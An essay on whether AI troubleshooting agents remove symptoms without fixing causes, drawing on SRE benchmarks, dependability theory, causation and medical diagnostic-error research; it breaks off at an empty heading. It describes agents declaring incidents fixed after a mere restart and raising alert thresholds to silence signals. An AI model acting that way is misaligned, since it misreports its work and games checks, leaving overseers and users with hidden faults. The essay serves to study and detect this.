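# Do AI troubleshooting agents fix symptoms instead of causes, and how would we detect it?

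## Faults, symptoms and what counts as a real fix

AI agents that repair software sometimes remove a problem's symptom without fixing its cause. The usual evidence of success is that an alert has stopped, but that can happen in either case. A better test is to recreate the conditions that produced the failure and see whether it recurs, using a check that the agent could not edit.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 staged failures in a live test system, asking for a diagnosis first and then a repair. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When the diagnosis was right, they cleared the failure in 68 to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether the testers had added unrelated disturbances. When it was wrong, they still cleared the failure in 22 to 62% of runs. Some of these agents noticed that the failure persisted and reconsidered, so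 not all of these runs were false fixes. But Clark and colleagues also saw agents clear failures without understanding the cause, by matching a familiar symptom to an action that worked. They add that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a loop that only restarts things clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems but leaves the defect in place.

A troubleshooting agent is a language model with tools that investigates a failure and proposes or carries out a fix. Some agents take a bug report or a failing test and edit the source code. Others, called SRE agents, look after running services. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the job of keeping large online services working. Clinicians face a similar difficulty when a treatment relieves a symptom but misses the disease, and several terms for how agents go wrong come from research on clinicians' diagnostic errors.

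### From alert to fix

An SRE agent's work usually starts with an alert, an automatic message that some measurement has passed a limit. The agent then reads the system's records, which include metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of one request through many components). In SREGym, the agents issued about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they made any change, such as editing a setting or restarting a component. For Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, one restart command made up 29 to 40% of the changes.

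*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability engineering, describes ideal troubleshooting as a loop. The engineer lists possible causes and tests them, either against the evidence or by making controlled changes to the system, until the tests support one of them. The engineer then corrects that cause and writes a review.

Commercial agents can stop earlier than that. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, which pursues several lines of investigation in parallel, settles on a root cause and selects a mitigation, meaning an action that restores service whether or not it removes the cause. A human must approve critical operations. After acting, the agent waits for a set period, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if the incident continues. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the documentation for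 its Azure SRE Agent, gives much the same order: diagnose, choose an action, check permissions, execute, verify. When these agents stop therefore depends largely on what they check during verification.

### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that the field still uses. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a broken disk. This definition implies that someone has to judge which cause to name.

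The three form a chain, which can be long. A bad disk makes a database return errors. The database's failure then acts as a fault for the web server that depends on it, so the web server fails too and customers see a blank page. The alert may well come from the web server, several links away from the disk. A symptom is any observable effect of the fault along this chain, including the alert.

The taxonomy also distinguishes active faults, which produce errors, from dormant ones, which don't, so a system with no symptoms may still contain a fault. Service restoration, the return from incorrect to correct service, differs from fault removal, since a system can return to correct service with all its faults intact.

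### One leak, four responses

In an invented example, a service uses 800 MB of memory when it starts. A bug makes it keep another 200 MB of memory it no longer needs every hour. At 2,000 MB, an alert fires and the service crashes. After *t* hours the service uses 800 + 200*t* MB, so it crashes six hours after each start.

The bug is the fault, the hoard of useless memory is the error, and the crash is the failure. A restart clears out the hoard and does nothing to the bug. An agent that receives the alert might respond in any of these ways:

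| Response | The leak | The service | The alert | The agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug and restart | Gone | Stays at 800 MB | Stays quiet | Fixed |
| Restart and say that the leak remains | Remains | Crashes in six hours | Quiet for six hours | Service restored, leak still open |
| Restart and declare the incident solved | Remains | Crashes in six hours | Quiet for six hours | Fixed |
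| Raise the alert threshold to 2,500 MB | Remains | Still down; crashes six hours after any later restart | Never fires again | Fixed |

Repairing the bug is a root-cause repair because it removes the fault, so the conditions that produced the failure no longer produce it. The restart with an honest report is a mitigation. The restart with a false report is symptom masking, which means removing a symptom while the fault remains and everyone treats the problem as solved. Both restarts have the same effect on the machine, but they differ in what people believe afterwards, and so in whether anyone looks for the leak.

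Raising the threshold to 2,500 MB is signal suppression, the form of masking that changes the alert, test or check but not the system's behaviour. It is the worst of the four here because the process dies at 2,000 MB, so the service will keep crashing without triggering an alert.

(Avižienis and colleagues use "fault masking" for something else, the deliberate use of spare components so that one fault does not reach the user. Even that respectable technique has a related danger, they warn: it can conceal a gradual loss of the spares.)

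For the first six hours, the alert looks the same whether the service was repaired or only restarted. But after one hour, the repaired service is using 800 MB of memory and the restarted one 1,000 MB. An agent that waits half an hour for the alert to clear would close the incident in either case. An agent that plots memory over time would have strong reason to suspect within a few hours that the restart hadn't fixed the fault.

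Scores built from symptoms have the same weakness. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe an SRE agent that measures the severity of a system's state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements, |*L*| the capacity lost, and the *w*s are positive weights. The agent keeps a set of changes if severity has not risen and undoes them otherwise. Applied to the leak, a restart would lower the score. So would the higher threshold, through the count of alerts alone. Chen and colleagues built the rule to stop an agent from making matters worse, and it is a sensible rule for that purpose. It gives no assurance that the leak has gone.

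### Cause as what an intervention changes

"Cause" is a loose word in most incident reports, and a test of repair needs a tighter one. The philosopher James Woodward offers it: roughly, *X* is a cause of *Y* if changing *X*, and nothing else that bears on *Y*, would change *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* writes the effect of a change from *x*′ to *x* as a difference,

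*Y*(do *x*, *B*) − *Y*(do *x*′, *B*)

where *B* stands for the background circumstances and "do" marks a value that an intervention has set, as opposed to one that somebody merely observed.

For the leaking service, let *X* be the leak rate and *Y* the number of crashes in 24 hours, with a restart after each crash. *B* includes the 2,000 MB limit and ordinary traffic. The service crashes four times when it leaks 200 MB an hour, at hours 6, 12, 18 and 24, and never crashes when the leak rate is zero. The leak causes the crashes in the sense that it makes a difference of four crashes a day.

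Woodward puts four conditions on the intervention. It alone must set the value of *X*. It must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. It must not itself result from something that affects *Y* by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of *Y* as they were.

The ban on side routes catches a mistake that is easy to make with software. Installing a patch normally restarts the service, which empties the memory whatever the patch contains, so a patch that does nothing appears to work for six hours. The encyclopedia gives the example of a drug that has no effect on an illness, but whose patients recover because taking a pill has a placebo effect. A tester can restart an unpatched copy at the same moment and compare the two, like the placebo group in a drug trial, or keep watching well past the sixth hour.

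Any check of a fix also needs to account for traffic. If the leak grows with the number of requests, halving the traffic slows it to 100 MB an hour, and the crash comes after twelve hours. A patch deployed on Friday evening may therefore seem to work only because traffic is lower over the weekend.

The raised threshold fails this test. In the example, rising memory use both triggers the alert and crashes the service, so changing the threshold leaves the crashes at four a day. The encyclopedia has an almost exact parallel in the barometer. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings on the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but moving it by hand doesn't affect the weather.

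### The objection that there is no root cause

Some of the best-known writers on safety reject the idea of a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He argues that complex systems have layers of defence that stop most single failures, so an accident requires several small failures together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. These systems also always contain many flaws, most of which do no harm. In his view, people name one contributor as the root cause afterwards to satisfy a social need to blame something specific, and their choice has little to do with how the failure happened.

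The engineer John Allspaw applied the argument to websites in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012). He argues against treating an outage as a row of dominoes in which the investigator has to find the first one. That view appeals to people under pressure because managers want a quick answer and a single cause leaves only one thing to fix.

The leak example supports them. Suppose the memory limit had been 6,000 MB. The service would then last 26 hours, and a team that released a new version every day, with a restart each time, would never see a crash. The leak could remain for a year until a public holiday, when nobody releases a new version and the service crashes. By the interventionist definition, the bug, the limit and the missed release are all causes, because changing any one of them would have prevented that crash. Woodward's account gives no reason to call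 one of them the root cause.

The objection is right about accidents, and Google's chapter and the 2004 taxonomy both allow for several faults acting together. It matters much less for testing repairs, because a test needs only a specified fault and specified conditions. For example, a test can check whether a service still crashes after a particular leak is removed, given the same traffic, limit and number of hours. The result doesn't depend on whether the leak counts as a "root" cause. Experimenters can be sure of the fault if they introduce it themselves, a method called fault injection, which SREGym uses to stage its failures. "Root-cause repair" is a usable term if it means removing such a fault, without implying that the fault acted alone.

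Specifying the conditions also settles whether raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 MB counts as a repair. With the higher limit, there are no crashes in a 24-hour test, but they return in a 48-hour test without a release. The higher limit is therefore a mitigation, and the shorter test would not reveal this.

This reply does not fully answer another of Cook's arguments. The mixture of hidden flaws in a system keeps changing, so the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice, and a remedy aimed at the last one may achieve little. That seems right for a rare catastrophe, in which case passing a replay of the old conditions would be weak evidence of safety. The argument is weaker for a fault that brings the service down every six hours. Allspaw does not want engineers to give up on causes, and thinks an open investigation is worthwhile under any model of causation.

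### Why restoring service often comes first

The restart can still be the right first step. Google's chapter tells engineers in a major outage to ignore any instinct to look for the root cause first. "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", since users gain nothing from an investigation while the system dies. The chapter compares this to the training of novice pilots, who learn to fly the aircraft first in an emergency and troubleshoot second. If a bug is corrupting data that nobody could recover, the right emergency action is sometimes to freeze the system.

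Time is the main reason. Jennifer Mace of Google, in O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, recommends that teams judge themselves on time to mitigate instead of time to fix, because it is very hard to speed up the understanding of a problem. Chen and colleagues make the same point about agents: moving work off a faulty machine, rebooting a component or reverting a recent change can all succeed with the cause unknown. If the leak in the example takes three days to find, a restart every six hours means twelve short interruptions. Waiting for the diagnosis means three days with no service. Planned restarts even have a name in the 2004 taxonomy, "software rejuvenation", and count as a legitimate way to clear the effects of ageing before they cause a failure. (Restarts do not work on everything. Some failures outlast the event that triggered them.)

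Anyone who restores service first must still keep the evidence. Google explicitly calls for this in its chapter and gives logs as the example. It matters more with a memory leak, because the restart wipes the memory that would show what had piled up. A careful agent would save a copy of that memory before restarting anything.

A stopgap also has to leave the fault recorded as work someone still has to do. Under Google's *Incident management guide*, teams write an honest review after an incident, agree on target dates for the corrective work and add that work to the backlog. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which an agent helps at every stage, from the first alert to filing those tasks. A restart is good practice within such a process. It becomes a failing when the agent conceals or never notices that the fault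 remains, or when the stopgap becomes permanent by default.

An example in Microsoft's documentation, written to advertise the product, shows how easily a stopgap can become permanent. An alert reports high memory on a service, and the agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, with no recent release. Its notes from past incidents record that a restart resolved a similar issue. It recommends a restart, a human approves, memory drops to 42%, and the agent reports "Incident resolved". The agent never explains the climb, and it treats the earlier restart as evidence for another one, although a recurrence is at least as good a reason to suspect that the earlier restart repaired nothing. The same documentation says that the agent can open a work item for engineers to follow up, and if it had done so here, the restart would have been an ordinary mitigation.

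## Diagnostic error in medicine: what is known and what is disputed

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how doctors reach diagnoses and how they miss them. That work produced terms such as "premature closure" and "anchoring", and researchers have long argued about whether these terms explain errors or only describe them afterwards.

### What counts as a diagnostic error

In a widely used definition, the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a diagnostic error as a failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to tell the patient what the explanation is. It sets no deadline for "timely" because some conditions take months to identify and others need an answer within minutes. A vague working diagnosis is not necessarily an error, since doctors narrow the possibilities as they go. Similarly, an agent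 that restarts a leaking service and reports that the leak remains has not necessarily made a diagnostic error.

The committee's definition depends on the result, not the doctor's reasoning. If a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray but another doctor spots it in time for the patient to get the right explanation, the committee calls this a near miss. A careful doctor can still commit an error by this definition if medicine does not yet recognise the disease. Other researchers count an error only if something went wrong in the process, or if the doctor missed a real opportunity to do better. These differences probably explain some of the variation in estimates of how common errors are. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that estimates from earlier research range from 5 to 23% of inpatients.

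The committee also points out that a wrong diagnosis may do no harm, for instance if the symptoms clear up anyway. The doctor and patient then have little reason to revisit the diagnosis. The SREGym agents that misdiagnosed a failure but still cleared it had just as little reason to revisit theirs.

### One hundred known errors

Much of the reputation of premature closure comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, by Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005). They collected 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine, from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. For each case they reviewed the records, interviewed the clinicians if they could, and listed what had contributed to the error.

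Seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. The other 93 had 548 identified contributing factors, almost six per case. Problems in the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65 cases, and problems in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74. All 93 had at least one kind of problem, so 65 + 74 − 93 = 46 had both.

The most common thinking problems were in putting the information together. The most frequent single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

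These figures describe errors that somebody had already noticed, most of them harmful, so they may not hold for diagnostic errors in general. A bigger weakness is that Graber and colleagues had no comparison group of correct diagnoses. Every doctor stops considering alternatives at some point, even when the diagnosis is right, so we can't tell whether stopping early causes errors without knowing how often it precedes a correct diagnosis.

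### The names for what goes wrong

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 100 biases in the general literature and nearly 40 in medicine. The table gives six that are relevant to troubleshooting. The painful leg, the bleed around the brain and the breathless patient are based on examples in that review. The man with prostate cancer comes from an experiment on medical students, described below. The fentanyl patch comes from *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017), and the heart failure case comes from a review by the hospital physician Nikhil Mull.

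| Term | Meaning | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately | A patient with diabetes has a red, warm, painful leg. The doctor diagnoses a skin infection and never asks about recent surgery, which would have raised the possibility of a blood clot. |
| Anchoring | Holding to an early hypothesis despite later evidence | A man with abdominal pain once had prostate cancer. The doctor suspects that it has returned, and still thinks so after the examination shows signs of liver disease. |
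| Search satisficing | Ending the search once one plausible explanation turns up | An unconscious patient is wearing a patch that releases fentanyl, a strong opioid. The doctor removes it and doesn't look for a second one. |
| Availability | Judging a diagnosis likelier because it comes easily to mind | A doctor who recently missed a bleed around the brain suspects one in the next patient with a headache. |
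| Confirmation bias | Seeking or crediting only the evidence that fits the favoured diagnosis | A doctor who favours asthma in a breathless patient notes the lack of sharp chest pain, which counts against a clot in the lung, and passes over a swollen calf, which counts for one. |
| Diagnostic momentum | A tentative diagnosis hardens as it passes between clinicians, with no new evidence | The emergency department admits a woman with "heart failure". A night doctor with six other admissions can't reach the colleague who saw her, examines her quickly and hands her on. |

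The categories overlap a good deal. For example, Hartigan and colleagues illustrate premature closure with a missed second fracture on a hand X-ray, which would illustrate search satisficing equally well.

Prakash and colleagues provide some of the missing information about correct diagnoses. They reviewed 70 sessions in which newly qualified doctors treated a simulated patient with an emergency such as internal bleeding or a narcotic overdose. Two assessors judged each session and counted a bias only if they agreed on it. The assessors found search satisficing in 90% of sessions, premature closure in 79% and anchoring in 76%.

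Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions. Premature closure occurred in 55 sessions, so even if it occurred in all 13 that ended without a correct diagnosis, at least 42 of the 55 ended with one. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnoses, though. In these simulated emergencies, most young doctors closed early, and this usually didn't stop them from finding the problem.

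### Timing premature closure

All of these counts rely on somebody watching a doctor or reading the notes, then deciding which label fits. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead tried to measure premature closure by how long readers spent on a case. They reasoned that a misleading clue could lead the reader to settle on an answer and skim the rest, which would take less time, or to weigh two competing diagnoses, which would take more.

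Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases, all based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. One is the man with the old prostate cancer in the table above, a 45-year-old lawyer who drinks heavily. His examination and blood tests point to cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, but his cancer history strongly suggests some other disease. The researchers call this kind of detail a salient distracting feature.

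Each case had three versions, with the distracting feature at the beginning, at the end or absent. Every student saw four cases in each version and no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the researchers divided the time spent on each screen by the number of words on it. Two judges gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

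| Distracting feature | Average accuracy | Errors that matched the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

In either position, the feature lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors it suggested. Students who saw it at the beginning also read 11% faster than those who never saw it. Nobody slowed down, so the results count against the idea that competing diagnoses caused the errors and fit premature closure quite well.

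The results are less clear on whether an early clue does more damage than a late one. Accuracy for the two positions (0.11 and 0.17) did not differ significantly. Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that confirmation bias could have produced the faster reading, if students went through the later screens only to verify what they already believed. The instructions told students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which comes close to asking for premature closure. The students scored only 0.27 even without a distraction, so many of them probably didn't know enough to diagnose the cases under any conditions.

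Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early, wrong idea, not as a bias: "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure."

### Norman's reply

In *The stories the data can tell* (2026), published with the experiment in *Medical Education*, Geoff Norman praises the study but doubts the interpretation. The students could not have known which detail the experimenters had chosen as a distraction. To them, the old cancer was one more piece of clinical information. A rational reasoner ought to change a diagnosis in response to new information, so Norman sees no need to call this a bias.

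His argument rests on Bayes' rule. For two diagnoses *A* and *B* and a clue *c*,

P(*A*|*c*) / P(*B*|*c*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*c*|*A*) / P(*c*|*B*)]

The odds of *A* against *B* after seeing the clue equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more common the clue is with *A* than with *B*. Suppose that *B* is at first three times as likely as *A*, and that the clue is six times as common with *A*. The new odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, so *A* is now twice as likely as *B*. A perfect reasoner would switch to *A*, and would be wrong whenever the experimenter had picked a patient with *B*. Norman reports that he used AI to model such a calculation for the cirrhosis case, and that the result confirmed his point.

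This is a good objection to treating the drop in accuracy as proof of faulty thinking, but it explains the reading times less well. Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner uses all of the evidence, and the order of the clues doesn't matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order. But students who saw the clue first apparently paid less attention to the later screens.

It is also unclear how the rest of the case should have changed the odds. *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study with the same method, described distracting features as findings unrelated to the patient's problem. But the lawyer's irregular liver and abnormal blood tests are clearly related to it. A reasoner who weighed them properly might well have returned to cirrhosis. Weighing them properly requires medical knowledge, namely how common each finding is in each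 disease. Whether doctors err because they lack medical knowledge is the older and larger dispute.

### Bias or missing knowledge

Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine, is the best-known advocate of the view that biases cause many diagnostic errors. In this view, doctors rely mostly on fast, intuitive judgement, which works well except when a case only resembles a familiar pattern. The doctor then knows enough to make the right diagnosis but does not stop to use that knowledge. The proposed remedy is to notice when intuition may be wrong and switch to slow, deliberate reasoning. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed general checklists that would force doctors to reflect, and specific ones that list diseases doctors should not miss.

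The 2005 study supports this view, since its reviewers rarely found faulty knowledge. The simulations also support it to a degree. Prakash and colleagues reviewed what the young doctors had told a senior colleague at the end of each session and found that all of them knew how the conditions present, though many did not fully know how to manage them.

Norman and his McMaster colleague Sandra Monteiro emphasize the role of knowledge. In *How do doctors / nurses / paramedics / physician assistants etc. think?*, Monteiro objects that many of the psychology experiments behind the theory of biases recruited people because they knew nothing about the subject. Such experiments can't show whether knowledge would have protected them from bias.

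*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* comes closer to testing this. Sixty-two internal medicine residents in the Netherlands first worked on cases of certain diseases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like the diseases they had just seen but were something else. Finally, they took a test, with at most two seconds per item, on the findings that distinguish one look-alike disease from another. Residents with less of this knowledge averaged 0.97 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, and those with more averaged 0.35.

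The researchers measured doctors' knowledge rather than assigning it, so the more knowledgeable doctors may have differed in other ways too. Still, their results are better evidence than a reviewer's opinion about what a doctor was thinking. They suggest that a recent case can lead a doctor towards the wrong answer, and that knowing what distinguishes the two diseases does much to prevent this. Al Essa and colleagues largely agree, naming lack of knowledge as a basis for susceptibility to bias.

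The disagreement affects how to reduce errors. If biases are the main problem, it makes sense to train doctors to recognise them, though Norman notes in his reply that there is little evidence that such training reduces errors. If lack of knowledge is the main problem, telling a doctor to slow down does not supply the missing knowledge.

### Labelling a bias after the outcome is known

Another difficulty for the bias account is that experts can't agree on when a bias is present. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and pick out the biases in each from a list. The physicians had a special interest in the subject, since they were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The cases were ambiguous. Half ended with an outcome implying a correct diagnosis, and half with one implying an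 error.

The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on any particular bias ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is almost no agreement.

This considerably weakens the 2005 findings. Graber and colleagues identified errors using more definitive information that arrived later, so their reviewers always knew that the diagnosis had been wrong. Some of the premature closure they found may have been ordinary reasoning that happened to lead to a wrong diagnosis.

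Surveys of doctors about their own mistakes have the same problem. For *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 doctors about their most memorable diagnostic error. The doctors attributed each error to an average of 3.08 biases, and 60% of them reported anchoring. For *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022) asked 387 doctors about the same ten biases, and anchoring accounted for only 11%. Differences in how the surveys asked the question may explain much of the gap, in which case neither figure is much evidence of how often anchoring occurs. Kunitomo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not consider lack of knowledge, so their survey could hardly have found it to be a common cause.

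Zwaan's result applies to anyone who reads the record of an agent's failed repair and concludes that the agent "anchored". Reviewers can at least reduce the problem by labelling the record before they learn how the repair turned out. The result does not affect experiments like the one by Al Essa and colleagues, which count wrong answers and measure time.

### Whether relieving a symptom hides its cause

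Mull lists starting treatment before a firm diagnosis among the things that raise the risk of error. For a similar reason, surgeons for decades withheld strong painkillers from patients with acute abdominal pain until they knew the cause. They feared the drugs might hide signs of a condition that needed surgery.

Cochrane's *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain* found eight randomised trials in searches up to 2009 and concluded that opioids relieved pain without increasing the risk of a wrong diagnosis or a wrong treatment decision.

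Payne and Neupane (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations*, are more cautious. In a trial with results for 153 adults, doctors reached an accurate diagnosis for 86% of patients on morphine and 85% on a placebo. The margin of error on the difference runs from 11 points worse with morphine to 12 points better. Smaller trials gave 64% against 67% and, in patients aged 65 and over, 80% against 78%. None of this points to harm, but trials of this size could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. Payne and Neupane nevertheless advise against routinely delaying pain relief for fear of interfering with the diagnosis.

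Morphine did sometimes change what doctors found on examination. In the trial of older patients, for instance, abdominal rigidity changed more often after morphine than after placebo. This probably did little harm because pain and rigidity are only part of the evidence. Morphine doesn't cure an inflamed appendix, so a scan or a blood test can still reveal it. The doctors in these trials were also still looking for a cause, so the results don't show whether it is safe for a patient who feels better after morphine to go home without a diagnosis.

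Suspected brain lymphoma shows the opposite pattern. Corticosteroids can quickly improve the patient's symptoms and shrink the tumour on a scan. But they can do the same for tumefactive demyelination, an inflammatory disease that can look very similar, so doctors can't tell from the improvement which disease they are treating. They usually need a biopsy to find out, and the steroids may have made the biopsy less reliable. *Corticosteroid response and biopsy decisions in tumefactive demyelination* (Wang and Guo, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The lesion can shrink or shift, so that a needle aimed from an old scan reaches the wrong tissue. The drug can also kill the lymphoma cells and leave cells that look like inflammation, so even a well-aimed biopsy can point to the wrong disease.

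In a pooled analysis of 19 studies with 1,226 patients, cited by Wang and Guo, a biopsy was about twice as likely to give no diagnosis if the patient had taken steroids beforehand (risk ratio 2.1, margin of error 1.1 to 4.1). The risk seems to depend on whether any lesion is left to sample. In *Influence of preoperative corticosteroid treatment on rate of diagnostic surgeries*, a study from four Austrian centres, every patient still had a visible lesion before the operation. Surgeons obtained a diagnosis in 68 of 70 patients who had taken steroids and 71 of 73 who had not.

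These studies include only patients who were eventually diagnosed with lymphoma. Someone whose tumour disappeared on steroids, and whose doctors diagnosed inflammation, would not appear in the figures until the disease came back, so the true risk could be higher. *Evidence-based expert consensus on the management of primary central nervous system lymphoma*, a set of Chinese guidelines, states that no one has run a prospective controlled study. It recommends withholding steroids before the biopsy if the patient's condition allows it.

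Morphine dulls one symptom but leaves the diseased organ unchanged, whereas steroids alter the tissue that the pathologist needs to examine. Restarting the leaking service is closer to giving steroids, because it too destroys evidence of the cause. When a patient's brain swelling is too dangerous for doctors to wait for a biopsy, Wang and Guo advise that before giving the first dose of steroids, they record the state of the lesion, the planned biopsy site and the reason for treatment.

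## How models settle on a diagnosis too early

Language models make many of the errors that clinicians call premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing. They answer before they have enough information, request too little of it, and sometimes fail to correct a poor first answer. Much of the evidence comes from medical cases, because researchers can reveal a case to a model piece by piece and watch its answer change. But some results don't fit the comparison with doctors. In one set of tests, agents kept investigating long after they should have stopped.

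### Reasoning failures in simulated outages

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning failures in models diagnosing faults in cloud systems. They used 300 fault cases from two test systems, an easier one with 24 components and a harder one with 60. For each case, a model received the alerts and had to give three possible root causes, ranked by likelihood. It either answered at once, using a map of the system, or worked step by step with tools for exploring the map. The researchers tested six open models in various set-ups, for a total of 48,000 runs. The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its three guesses in at most 36% of runs on the easier system and 9% on the harder one.

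The researchers then read a sample of trajectories, the records of what a model wrote, which tools it called and what came back. From these they drew up a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure, from inventing evidence to getting the arithmetic wrong. GPT-5 checked 3,073 trajectories against the list. For each failure, Riddell and colleagues compared *p*₁, the share of correct answers among trajectories with the failure, with *p*₀, the share among those without it:

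risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

relative risk = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Suppose that 12 of 100 trajectories with a given failure are correct, compared with 30 of 100 without it. The risk difference is −0.18, a drop of 18 percentage points. The relative risk is 0.4, so a correct answer is 60% less likely when the failure is present. Reporting both figures helps when success is rare, because a fall from 3% to 1% is only two percentage points but removes two thirds of the correct answers.

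Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to update a belief. When any of these was present, correct answers were at least 45% less likely, a difference of at least 15 percentage points.

These associations don't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. A hard fault could make a model both repeat itself without making progress and answer wrongly. The scoring may also explain part of the result. GPT-5 marked a trajectory as anchored if the model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. An answer counted as correct if any of the model's three guesses was right. A model that considers few alternatives probably makes less varied guesses, which gives it fewer chances to be right.

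Hindsight is another problem, as it was for Zwaan's physicians. GPT-5 was apparently given the true cause, because its instructions describe the cause as "context only" and say not to mark a failure just because the answer was wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled trajectories and reported agreement of κ = 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but that doesn't remove the effect of hindsight.

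Papers use "anchoring" to mean different things. Its usual clinical meaning is holding to a hypothesis despite later evidence, which Riddell and colleagues call "failure to update belief". They use "anchoring" for exploring alternatives too little, which is closer to premature closure. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), "narrative anchoring" means that a model gives a different answer to the same clinical facts when the patient's story is told in a different voice. Rates of "anchoring" from different papers are therefore not comparable.

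Finally, the six models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and were already well behind the best models when the study came out, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in these ways. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence of what goes wrong at each step of an investigation.

### The first hypothesis

In an emergency department, a triage nurse asks what the trouble is, takes some measurements and a short history, and assigns an urgency level from 1 to 5. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models read longer and longer excerpts of each conversation and predicted the urgency level after each excerpt. The first excerpt contained only the opening four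 turns, in which the patient states the main complaint.

The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete written record. They did worse with the conversations and hardly improved after the first four turns. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, but deleting the opening turns changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and the effect persisted through the rest of the conversation.

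Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the complaint. Another of their tests suggests a different reading. When they moved the opening turns to the end of the conversation, agreement returned to its usual level as soon as the models reached them. If the models were attached to whatever came first, a complaint that arrived last should have counted for less. Each prediction also depended only on the excerpt, so the model had no earlier answer of its own to defend. The models seem to have given too much weight to one kind of information, wherever it appeared. (Shuffling the turns did change the scores, so order may matter as well.)

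A troubleshooting agent often gets its first hypothesis from the person who reports the problem. This resembles diagnostic momentum between clinicians. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's wrong theory misleads an agent, using 200 troubleshooting scenarios on eight emulated computer networks. In 80 scenarios, the network had a real fault and the user described its symptoms accurately. The user blamed a healthy device in another 24 and gave the wrong cause in 24 more.

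The three agents were Claude Code, a simple agent running on GPT-5, and SADE, which uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds troubleshooting playbooks. Their scores, out of 1, depended mostly on naming the right device and cause. A wrong suggestion from the user hardly changed the average score, which was 0.93 when the user was right, 0.96 when the user blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when the user gave the wrong cause.

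Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the kind of evidence available. Any agent that checks can see a stopped program or a missing route, and that evidence directly contradicts the user. The triage models could not run tests and had to judge how much each detail of a conversation mattered.

### Choosing the evidence

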